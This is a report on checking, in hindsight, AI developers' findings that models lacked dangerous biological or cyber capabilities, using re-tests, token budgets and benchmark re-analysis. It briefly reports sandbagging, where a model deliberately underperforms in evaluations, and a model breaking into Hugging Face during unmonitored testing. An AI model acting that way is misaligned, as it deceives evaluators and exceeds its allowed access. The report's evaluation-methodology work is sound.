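# Retrospective checks on findings that AI models lacked dangerous capabilities

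## What a below-threshold determination claims and how it can fail

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of these companies have published safety policies that define capability thresholds, the levels of ability that would call for stronger safeguards or further review. A below-threshold determination is a statement by a developer or an outside evaluator that a model has not reached such a threshold. Developers rely partly on this determination when deciding whether to release the model.

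A below-threshold determination describes one model, tested with the methods its evaluators had at the time. As people continue to use the model, researchers find better ways to elicit its capabilities, outside groups run their own tests, trials compare people who use it with people who do not, and occasionally someone commits a crime with it. All of this is evidence about whether the original determination was right. The evidence is hard to sort, mostly because a sentence like "the model does not reach our threshold" can make several different claims, and a finding that refutes one may not affect the others.

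### Who sets the thresholds

Developers define the capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation in AI governance, describes how the company originally defined capability levels, set the safeguards each would require, and committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on frameworks like this one, but the companies still write the wording. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, it kept its own framework as the foundation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers policies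 from at least twelve companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have at least one threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has two. The lower one covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "critical capability level" for a model that "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm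 at a severe scale.

All of these thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The baseline is therefore part of the threshold, and the companies use different ones. OpenAI's is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline year for its lower threshold, but for the higher one, on novel weapons, it gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a new model helps a novice much more than a 2021 search engine would, but no more than rival chatbots already do, it still reaches OpenAI's threshold. A critic who finds no uplift over everything on the internet in 2026, including rival chatbots, has not shown that the model is below that threshold.

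The adjectives in threshold definitions are also imprecise. OpenAI quantifies severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but leaves the size of "meaningful" assistance to judgment. Each company also has more than one threshold. OpenAI has Critical above High, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels beneath some of its critical ones, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Because a model can be below one threshold and above another, a determination means little unless it names the threshold.

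### From test results to a verdict

Evaluators can't read a model's abilities directly from its parameters. They have to draw them out through their choice of prompts, tools, computing budget and further training, a process called elicitation. Careless elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. In an October 2024 entry in its policy log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model write out its reasoning first. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

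OpenAI's current practice is more demanding. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the most capable settings, inside the best available scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even so, the company regards any one-time effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in the world. This implies that OpenAI does not think its own tests can establish what a model is unable to do, so a below-threshold determination needs more than those tests to support it. Elicitation comes up in only seven of the policies that METR compared.

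OpenAI first runs automated tests on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. If the scores are below these thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. It can also find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean expert probing, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The group also weighs how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not settle the decision. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and for major releases the company publishes the results and its reasoning. A smaller model that OpenAI derives from one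 below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a jump in ability, so a mistake about the original model can carry over to the smaller one.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level, early enough to cover the time until the next full assessment. A model that triggers an alert may not have reached the critical level, so staff assess how close it is. They may reset the alert if they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable. The company considers a model that has reached none of the critical levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. It writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and a commentary on the April update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the reliance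 on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a markedly more capable model. Its experts draft the report, colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. No score automatically determines their decision. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026 it conceded that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

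Anthropic has also changed what a below-threshold determination permits. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its lighter set of safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its heavier safeguards against non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and the thresholds now appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry.

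A developer that has to act before the evidence settles whether a model has a dangerous capability can make a precautionary determination. It treats the model as above the threshold because it cannot rule the capability out, without finding that the model has it. OpenAI did this with an unreleased model named Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that Astra *may* have Critical ability in cyberattack, and it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the decision later that month. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had replaced "may" with a positive finding. The company now believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person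 guiding each step. OpenAI had by then announced changes to its framework, but it judged Astra by the existing threshold. It had taken a milder precaution in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

A contrasting case came the same summer, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said no monitoring was running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had relied on an informal guess about the model's abilities to decide how closely to watch it, before there was any release decision to make.

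### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Let X be a dangerous task, such as breaking into a hardened network without human help. When a company announces that a model is below its threshold, a reader might interpret this as any of four claims.

"The model cannot do X" is the strongest claim. It covers every prompt, tool and budget that a person could feasibly use, including ones the evaluators never tried. "Our tests did not show X" describes only particular experiments on particular dates, so it can remain true even after the model is seen doing X. Inferring the first claim from the second requires assuming that the testers tried about as hard to elicit X as a determined user would, and most disputes about determinations are really about that assumption.

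The claim that a model "gives no meaningful uplift" is about how much the model helps people. A model might recite every step of a laboratory procedure and still add nothing for a reader who already has the textbook, or who lacks the manual skill that neither the model nor the textbook teaches. The claim that "the overall risk is low because safeguards hold" is about the product as the company runs it, with its refusals, filters, account bans and locked-down servers. This claim can be true even if the model itself is very good at the dangerous task. It can look identical to a below-threshold determination in a press release, but a developer who relies on it has not made one.

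The companies' own documents separate safeguards from the rest of the assessment. OpenAI has one report for capabilities and another for safeguards. Google DeepMind distinguishes inherent risk, before any protection, from the residual risk that remains afterwards, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters on the assessment against critical levels and on misuse safeguards. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It argues separately that harm from various kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated, and it lists among the limitations that "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

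| Claim | Later evidence that contradicts it | Later evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | The same model does X under a feasible method | The model helps with a crime much easier than X |
| Our tests did not show X | Someone finds a broken tool, a faulty grader or an omitted result in those tests | Someone else gets X with different methods |
| X gives no meaningful uplift | In a fair comparison, people with the model do markedly better | One person succeeds with the model's help |
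| Risk is low because safeguards hold | Users reliably get past the refusals, thieves take the model, or monitors miss serious misuse | A test shows that the model can do X with its safeguards off |

A jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model past its refusals, is evidence about safeguards, but it can also be evidence about ability. It contradicts the incapacity claim if it reveals an ability that the developer had said was absent, but adds nothing about ability if the developer's own testers had already seen the same thing. Evaluators can also mistake the effect of safeguards for a lack of ability. An evaluator who tests the public version of a model, gets nothing but refusals and records a score of zero has measured the safeguards, which is why OpenAI tests a version that seldom refuses.

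### Verdicts in hindsight

Once later evidence is available, four verdicts describe the original determination better than "right" or "wrong", because the same model can gain abilities after release without anyone retraining it.

A determination was **wrong when made** if testing with methods then available to a relevant user would have contradicted it. The relevant user is whoever the threshold is about, such as a novice for OpenAI's High level in biology or someone much better funded for Anthropic's threshold on novel weapons. Being wrong in this sense doesn't imply bad faith, since evaluators can work honestly and still run out of time.

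A below-threshold determination was **later overtaken** if it was correct when it was made but stopped being true of the same model as tools and methods improved. OpenAI's description of its own elicitation suggests that this should happen fairly often, so a company that has never recorded a case is probably not checking for them.

**Right but poorly supported** describes a conclusion that held even though the published evidence did not establish it. For example, a developer might clear a model based on forty multiple-choice questions about virology, and a large trial two years later might find that the model gave novices no help in the laboratory. The developer was right, but its method would have cleared a dangerous model just as readily. Anyone deciding how far to trust the developer's next verdict needs to know both facts.

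All other determinations are **unresolved**, meaning that no available evidence can yet confirm or contradict them. Many cases will start in this category, and some may stay there permanently unless someone has set a resolution rule in advance that specifies what evidence will count and by what date.

A **false alarm** is the opposite error, in which a developer treats a model as above a threshold that later evidence suggests it had not reached. If the developer had concluded that the model had the capability, a false alarm means that this finding was mistaken. If the determination was precautionary, the developer said only that it could not rule the capability out. That may have been true, and the caution may still have been justified despite the delays, refused customers and paused research. Counting both cases as the same error penalizes developers for admitting doubt.

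### Three invented cases

A determination can be correct when it is made and later be overtaken by better tools. For example, a developer releases a model in March after finding it below a cyber threshold. Even with the best scaffolds available, the model cannot break into the test networks. A year later, a programmer publishes a scaffold that keeps track of long tasks far better, and the same model, unchanged, breaks in.

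Small changes in the facts can change the verdict. If any competent user could have assembled the scaffold in a weekend from parts that were free to download at release, the method was effectively available then, and the determination was wrong when made. If the scaffold passes the difficult steps to a newer model, the success is due to the newer model, and the old determination is unaffected. Even if the determination was right when made and only "later overtaken", someone needs to make a new determination if the developer is still selling the model, because the model is now over the threshold. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

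A below-threshold determination can be wrong when it is made if the developer gives the model fewer attempts than users can afford. For example, a developer gives its model ten attempts at a break-in task, records ten failures, and determines that the model is below the threshold. At release, an ordinary user could already have paid for a hundred attempts. An outside group makes a hundred attempts, and the model succeeds.

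Even a competent developer can get this result. Suppose the model succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰, about 82 per cent, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87 per cent. The developer's ten failures and the outsiders' success were therefore both likely, and "Our tests did not show X" remains true. The outsiders' success may count for less against the determination if the user could not afford the attempts or could not recognise a success. If the larger budget had been two million dollars, it would have been beyond a novice but within reach of the teams that Anthropic has in mind for novel weapons, which might have millions to spend. A successful break-in is obvious, but a hundred laboratory protocols of which two are sound are not much use to someone who cannot tell which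 two.

A man who has written malicious software for ten years uses a model to write another program, and police find the chat logs. He would have produced the same program just as quickly without the model.

This case has little bearing on the determination, although newspapers would accurately report it as AI-built malware. If the developer had claimed that its safeguards would refuse or catch such requests, that claim has failed. The incapacity claim fails only if the program is the sort of thing the threshold describes, and thresholds set at catastrophic harm usually describe something far harder. The case does not count against the uplift claim, since by stipulation there was no uplift. It therefore gives no grounds for calling the determination right or wrong when made, and without other evidence the determination is unresolved.

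Outside an invented case, investigators seldom know what a criminal would have managed alone, and skill is only one thing a model can add. OpenAI's High level for cyberattack covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", so an expert who uses a model to attack fifty targets in the time he once needed for five might be evidence of that capability. Whether the wording covers such a case is open to argument. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the level requires "automating", while models might greatly boost human attackers well before they automate anything.

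### Why refuting is easier than confirming

"The model cannot do X" means that no feasible method gets the model to do X. Failed attempts can't prove this, however many there are, because an untried method might work, and one success would refute the claim.

If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate *p* still compatible with those failures, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. The true rate could be as high as 26 per cent after ten failures, 3 per cent after a hundred, and 1 per cent after three hundred. Even at a 1 per cent success rate, an attacker who can make three hundred attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. These bounds apply only to the setup that the testers used, so failures with one scaffold, however many, do not limit how high the success rate could be with another.

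A model may also fail an evaluation on purpose. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", where a model performs significantly differently in an evaluation than in real conditions, among the abilities it studies. OpenAI proposes either using elicitation that overcomes the problem or deliberately assuming the worst about what the model can do.

There are still ways to support a below-threshold finding. The best is to look for a step that nobody can skip. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths, so a model that plainly lacks one of them is below the level regardless of its other abilities. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from ideation to release, and in principle total failure at an indispensable stage is stronger evidence than mediocre scores on all five. A wide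 margin also helps, because a model that fails a far easier version of the task, even with generous tools, is unlikely to manage the hard version with just a better prompt. It is harder to say how wide the margin needs to be. Anthropic's first policy referred to a buffer for models scaled up sixfold, but in 2024 the company admitted that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions".

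To refute a claim that a model cannot do a task, a success must be real and come from the same model. It must also be on the task the threshold describes, not an easier stand-in, and without a human expert supplying the hard part. Nobody will run the true test for biological weapons, so even a very strong result on a harmless substitute leaves room for argument about how much it implies. A single success cannot refute a claim about uplift, because a novice who succeeded with the model might have succeeded without it. Supporting or contradicting such a claim takes a comparison between groups. A comparison that finds no difference may be inconclusive, like a run of failed attempts, because noise can hide a large benefit when there are few participants.

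Critics who say that a developer raised a false alarm by being too cautious have to show, themselves, that the capability was absent, with all the difficulties just described. Their task is harder because few outsiders can test the model with its safeguards off, since the developer's caution was meant to keep the capability out of reach.

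## Testing the same model again with stronger methods

The most direct check on a determination that a model is below a capability threshold is to retest the same model, changing only the method, and see whether the score changes. A higher score means that either the first test missed something or the second is flawed, whereas a newer model may score higher because of its training. Whether the determination was wrong when it was made depends on who could have used the better method at the time, and on whether the test was close enough to the capability in the threshold for the new score to be informative.

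Published re-tests rarely isolate the effect of stronger methods this cleanly. The headline numbers in the two best-known ones, both from 2024, compare different models. Both publications also report figures for the same model, but these are quoted less often.

### Two hacking benchmarks in 2024

In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small C++ programs. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Their prompt gave the model a whole source file and asked only for an input that would break the program. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked.

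Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically difficult. In June 2024 they described Naptime, a system that let a model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit answers for automatic checking, over up to 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests in Meta's paper. With Naptime it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 over ten attempts.

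Extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. GPT-4 Turbo also had twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt and scored only 0.20, all from partial solutions. The tools alone do not explain it either, since the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 over twenty attempts with Naptime and 0.19 without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 until Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt, telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. Its score then rose to as much as 0.72.

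The results on the "advanced memory corruption" tests are harder to interpret. The reported rise is from 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the best score of any model in Meta's paper, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Glazunov and Brand also added a tool that detects crashes more consistently. They later found that some of the programs had an easy, unintended solution, and reran the tests with that solution removed.

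| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption tests | Original tests | Easy solution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, better crash detection, 1 attempt | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, better crash detection, 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Better crash detection accounts for most of the improvement on a single attempt, which suggests that the original score was low partly because of a grading problem. Naptime helped much more when the model had twenty attempts. Even so, the fairest comparison is 0.32 against 0.55, a much smaller gain than the headline one.

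Glazunov and Brand did not think they had found a dangerous model. Every test program contained a bug that could be reached in a known way, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. They wrote that these tools still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, similarly writes that Meta's reasoning was wrong although the model was not in fact dangerous. Meta's conclusion was right but poorly supported, at least for the models Google re-tested, none of which was Meta's own.

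The other re-test used InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text called a flag. The challenges come from a practice site for high-school students. In March 2024 Google DeepMind researchers reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 challenges they used, and suggested that its ability to exploit vulnerabilities was low. That December Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported a score of 95 per cent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). They used GPT-4o to attempt the challenges and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, to plan the attempts. They did not re-test Gemini 1.0, so the increase from 29 to 95 per cent reflects both better methods and better models.

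The results for GPT-4o alone are more useful. With the benchmark's original set-up, which allowed ten actions per attempt and cut the output short, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 usable tasks in one attempt and 43 within ten. The team then installed more of the usual hacking tools, raised the limit to thirty actions, and had the model write out its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through. GPT-4o then solved 79 tasks within five attempts.

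These were ordinary methods, and the reason-then-act design, known as ReAct, dates from October 2022. The team also tested the version that had solved 81 tasks with one component changed at a time. It solved four fewer tasks when limited to ten actions again, and three fewer without the plan. It solved eight fewer without a feature that made the model write its commands and answers in the correct format. Only replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model made a bigger difference, with ten fewer tasks solved. So some of the earlier failures were probably just formatting errors.

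Some of the answers may have been in the model's training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks looked very simple. In one ordinary run, the agent used a web address that belonged to a different task. But GPT-4o would also have had any memorised answers in the first run, so memorisation can't easily explain a rise from 26 to 79. Turtayev and colleagues think the improvement is genuine. The improvement makes a low InterCode-CTF score poor evidence of weak hacking ability. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is near a threshold for catastrophic harm, because the challenges are for high-school students.

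### From one attempt to many

The formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, can be badly wrong when a model's average benchmark score is used for *p*. GPT-4o solved about 31 per cent of the InterCode-CTF tasks in one attempt. If it had a 31 per cent chance on every task, ten attempts would have brought it to about 97 per cent, but it reached only 51 per cent.

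The formula applies to each task separately, and more attempts don't help with a task that the model always solves or never solves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

Suppose that GPT-5's success rate on each of the mixed tasks is one half, and that a developer has set a cutoff of 60 per cent for the test. The expected score after *k* attempts is then

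S(*k*) = ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) + ⅓ × 0.

The model scores 50 per cent with one attempt and 58 per cent with two, both below the cutoff, but crosses it with three attempts, scoring 62.5 per cent. No number of attempts takes it above 67 per cent, so it would never reach a cutoff of 70 per cent this way. Someone who applied the formula to the average score would have predicted 87.5 per cent after three attempts and wrongly concluded that the model crosses both cutoffs. A developer can prevent this mistake by publishing the success rate for each task along with the average.

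How a test is scored can matter more than which model is tested. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model with a 10 per cent success rate quite easily. But the company admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind.

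That admission removes some of the evidence for determinations that relied on the affected tests, though it does not show that any particular determination was wrong. A later comparison suggests how much scores can vary between testers. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. If they are even roughly comparable, the difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

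Counting any success among many attempts is fair only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let models answer the same question repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmission raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. A score over many attempts is therefore more realistic for hacking, where success is usually obvious, than for laboratory work.

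### Larger token budgets

An evaluator can also let a single attempt run longer by raising the token budget. This budget limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) the model can read and write before the evaluator stops it. Until late 2025, larger budgets seldom changed the results much, because models lost track of long tasks or could not recover from mistakes.

That changed with models released around November 2025. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with Irregular, a security company, in which models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a tool that condensed their earlier work so that they could keep going. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further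 gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last.

AISI's runs still cost little, averaging around $10 at the 50-million-token limit, with the most expensive under $60. At $10 a run, a model that succeeds on only 2 per cent of attempts costs about $500 per success, which a novice could afford. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of simulated attacks on whole networks, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no special technical skill from the operator. A developer that tests with a small budget therefore can't argue that ordinary users couldn't have got a better result.

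Allowing a model to use more tokens can greatly increase its measured ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate, rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with 50 million. AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a developer that keeps the same budget from year to year will underestimate its models by more each time.

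McFadyen and colleagues had ten models attempt 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five times each. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, which the researchers defined as gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in token budget. Their final scores are therefore lower bounds. As an illustration, AISI has suggested that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million and so cross a threshold, but it did not name a finding that had failed in this way.

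Larger budgets do not help with everything. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one also added 0.3 points. The gain depends partly on the starting budget, since software scores rose considerably between 1 million and 10 million tokens. AISI thinks extra budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

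METR had already found a case where better tools made little difference. Critics had suspected that models performed worse in METR's simple, general-purpose scaffolds than in the commercial coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of the samples, or about half, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. This is decent evidence that METR's original estimates did not badly understate what the two models could do, although a quite different method might have done better.

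A re-test also has to use the same model, and different versions can share a name. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. AISI warned that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. If an outside group succeeds with a later checkpoint, the developer's finding about the earlier one may still have been correct.

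Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the developer should consider what the model could do after such training as well as what it can do at release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, and concluded that even these did not reach the High level. Testing these versions gives a stronger basis for a determination than testing the released version alone. METR added gpt-oss-120b to its time-horizon measurements that month, but METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the result doesn't check the biological finding.

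### Revising estimates without running the model again

An estimate can also change when researchers go back over results they already have. METR gives models about 230 tasks and fits a curve to their successes and failures. It models the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow.

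The correction raised some estimates and lowered others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the error had tended to inflate the 50 per cent horizons of strong models and reduce those of weak ones. Recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent after the correction. But the error had also lowered the 80 per cent horizons of models in general, so an evaluator using those to judge what a model could do reliably would have underestimated it.

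Estimates of a model's time horizon can be fragile when the model has solved most of the available tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, which made up about 15 per cent of the set. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of unusually good results caused the difference. If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, the model would have crossed it only with the public tasks included.

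With this curve, a model's estimated horizon can fall when the model does better. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and so extended it towards longer tasks. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models, but left them within the published margins of error, which often span a factor of two in each direction. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

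Re-analysis of this kind can show that a developer was wrong about whether its results crossed a threshold, but it can't reveal an ability that the original runs failed to bring out. Anyone who looks only for underestimates will miss overestimates, including those that lead to false alarms.

### Academic tests of older models

Many academic papers, a natural source of independent evidence about what models can do, test models that are already out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched 112,303 records from 2022 to 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI.

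The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most papers did not say when their tests took place, so the researchers usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The two groups of papers may differ in other ways, but the larger figure depends heavily on the assumed dates.

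Missing details about method are a bigger problem for checking a determination. Among papers with available full text that tested models capable of extended reasoning, only 21.2 per cent (111 of 524) reported the reasoning mode setting. Without that setting, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a low score reflects the model or its settings. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

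Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap between the tested model and the best available one was about the same for papers with negative and positive conclusions. They did not re-test any models, and they stress that this gap does not measure how far a paper's conclusions are from the truth. Their audit gives no reason to think that a particular developer's determination was wrong, but it is a reason to check which model an academic paper tested, and how, before accepting the paper as confirmation of such a determination.

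### When a higher score overturns a determination

A developer that relies on a test to rule out a capability usually argues that a dangerous model would pass the test, this model fails it, and so this model is not dangerous. If the model passes a re-test, that argument no longer holds. Passing does not prove that the model is dangerous, however, because a harmless model might pass too.

The significance of a successful re-test depends on how difficult the test is. High-school hacking challenges can help rule out a capability, since a model that fails them under good conditions is unlikely to break into a hardened network, but passing them proves very little. Completing a simulated attack on a whole corporate network is much closer to what a cyber threshold describes. If a developer cleared a model because it failed such a test, and the same model then passed with a larger budget, the developer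 would have a lot to explain. A successful re-test should prompt the kind of "deep dive" that OpenAI's framework provides for, and the original determination remains unresolved until someone does one.

How widely available the new method was also matters. Anyone with an account could have spent more on tokens, and the ReAct design had been public for over a year when Google DeepMind published its InterCode-CTF results. But specialists at Google had been developing Naptime since the middle of 2023, so its results are better evidence of what a well-funded group could do in 2024 than of what a novice could do. For a threshold that concerns novices, the one-sentence change to Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt is more relevant than Naptime's debugger.

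An outsider also needs to know what result the developer would have considered worrying, and Stein-Perlman found that developers mostly did not say. OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they had not solved enough professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them without internet access, and the company did not specify what score would have been enough. If a re-test had raised the score to 90 per cent, it would not have crossed any cutoff that OpenAI had published.

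## Outside tests and readings of developers' biological findings

Nobody will test a model by actually making a biological weapon with its help, so outsiders can check a developer's biological finding either by testing the model on a harmless substitute or by reading the developer's report and asking whether its results justify its conclusion. A test may show that the finding was false, but a reading usually shows only that the published support for it was weak. Researchers did both for OpenAI's April 2025 finding that its o3 model was below the company's High threshold for biology.

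### The evidence on o3

In o3's system card, the report it issued with the model, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 below High in biology and in the two other areas that its framework tracks. But the card also described OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of giving novices the kind of help that High describes, and predicted that they would cross the threshold in the near future. In June 2025, OpenAI still placed o3 "below the High capability threshold", as quoted by the news site BGR. That month, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High.

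The card's biological evidence comes from four written tests, which OpenAI ran on the release version of o3 and on a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.

| Test | Human scores | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage without refusals; OpenAI thought the test was nearly too easy to be useful |
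| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, one answer to choose | Average 40% | Above average, like every other model in the comparison |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols, short written answers | Median 42%, consensus 54% (19 PhD scientists) | Every version below the consensus; one version above the median |
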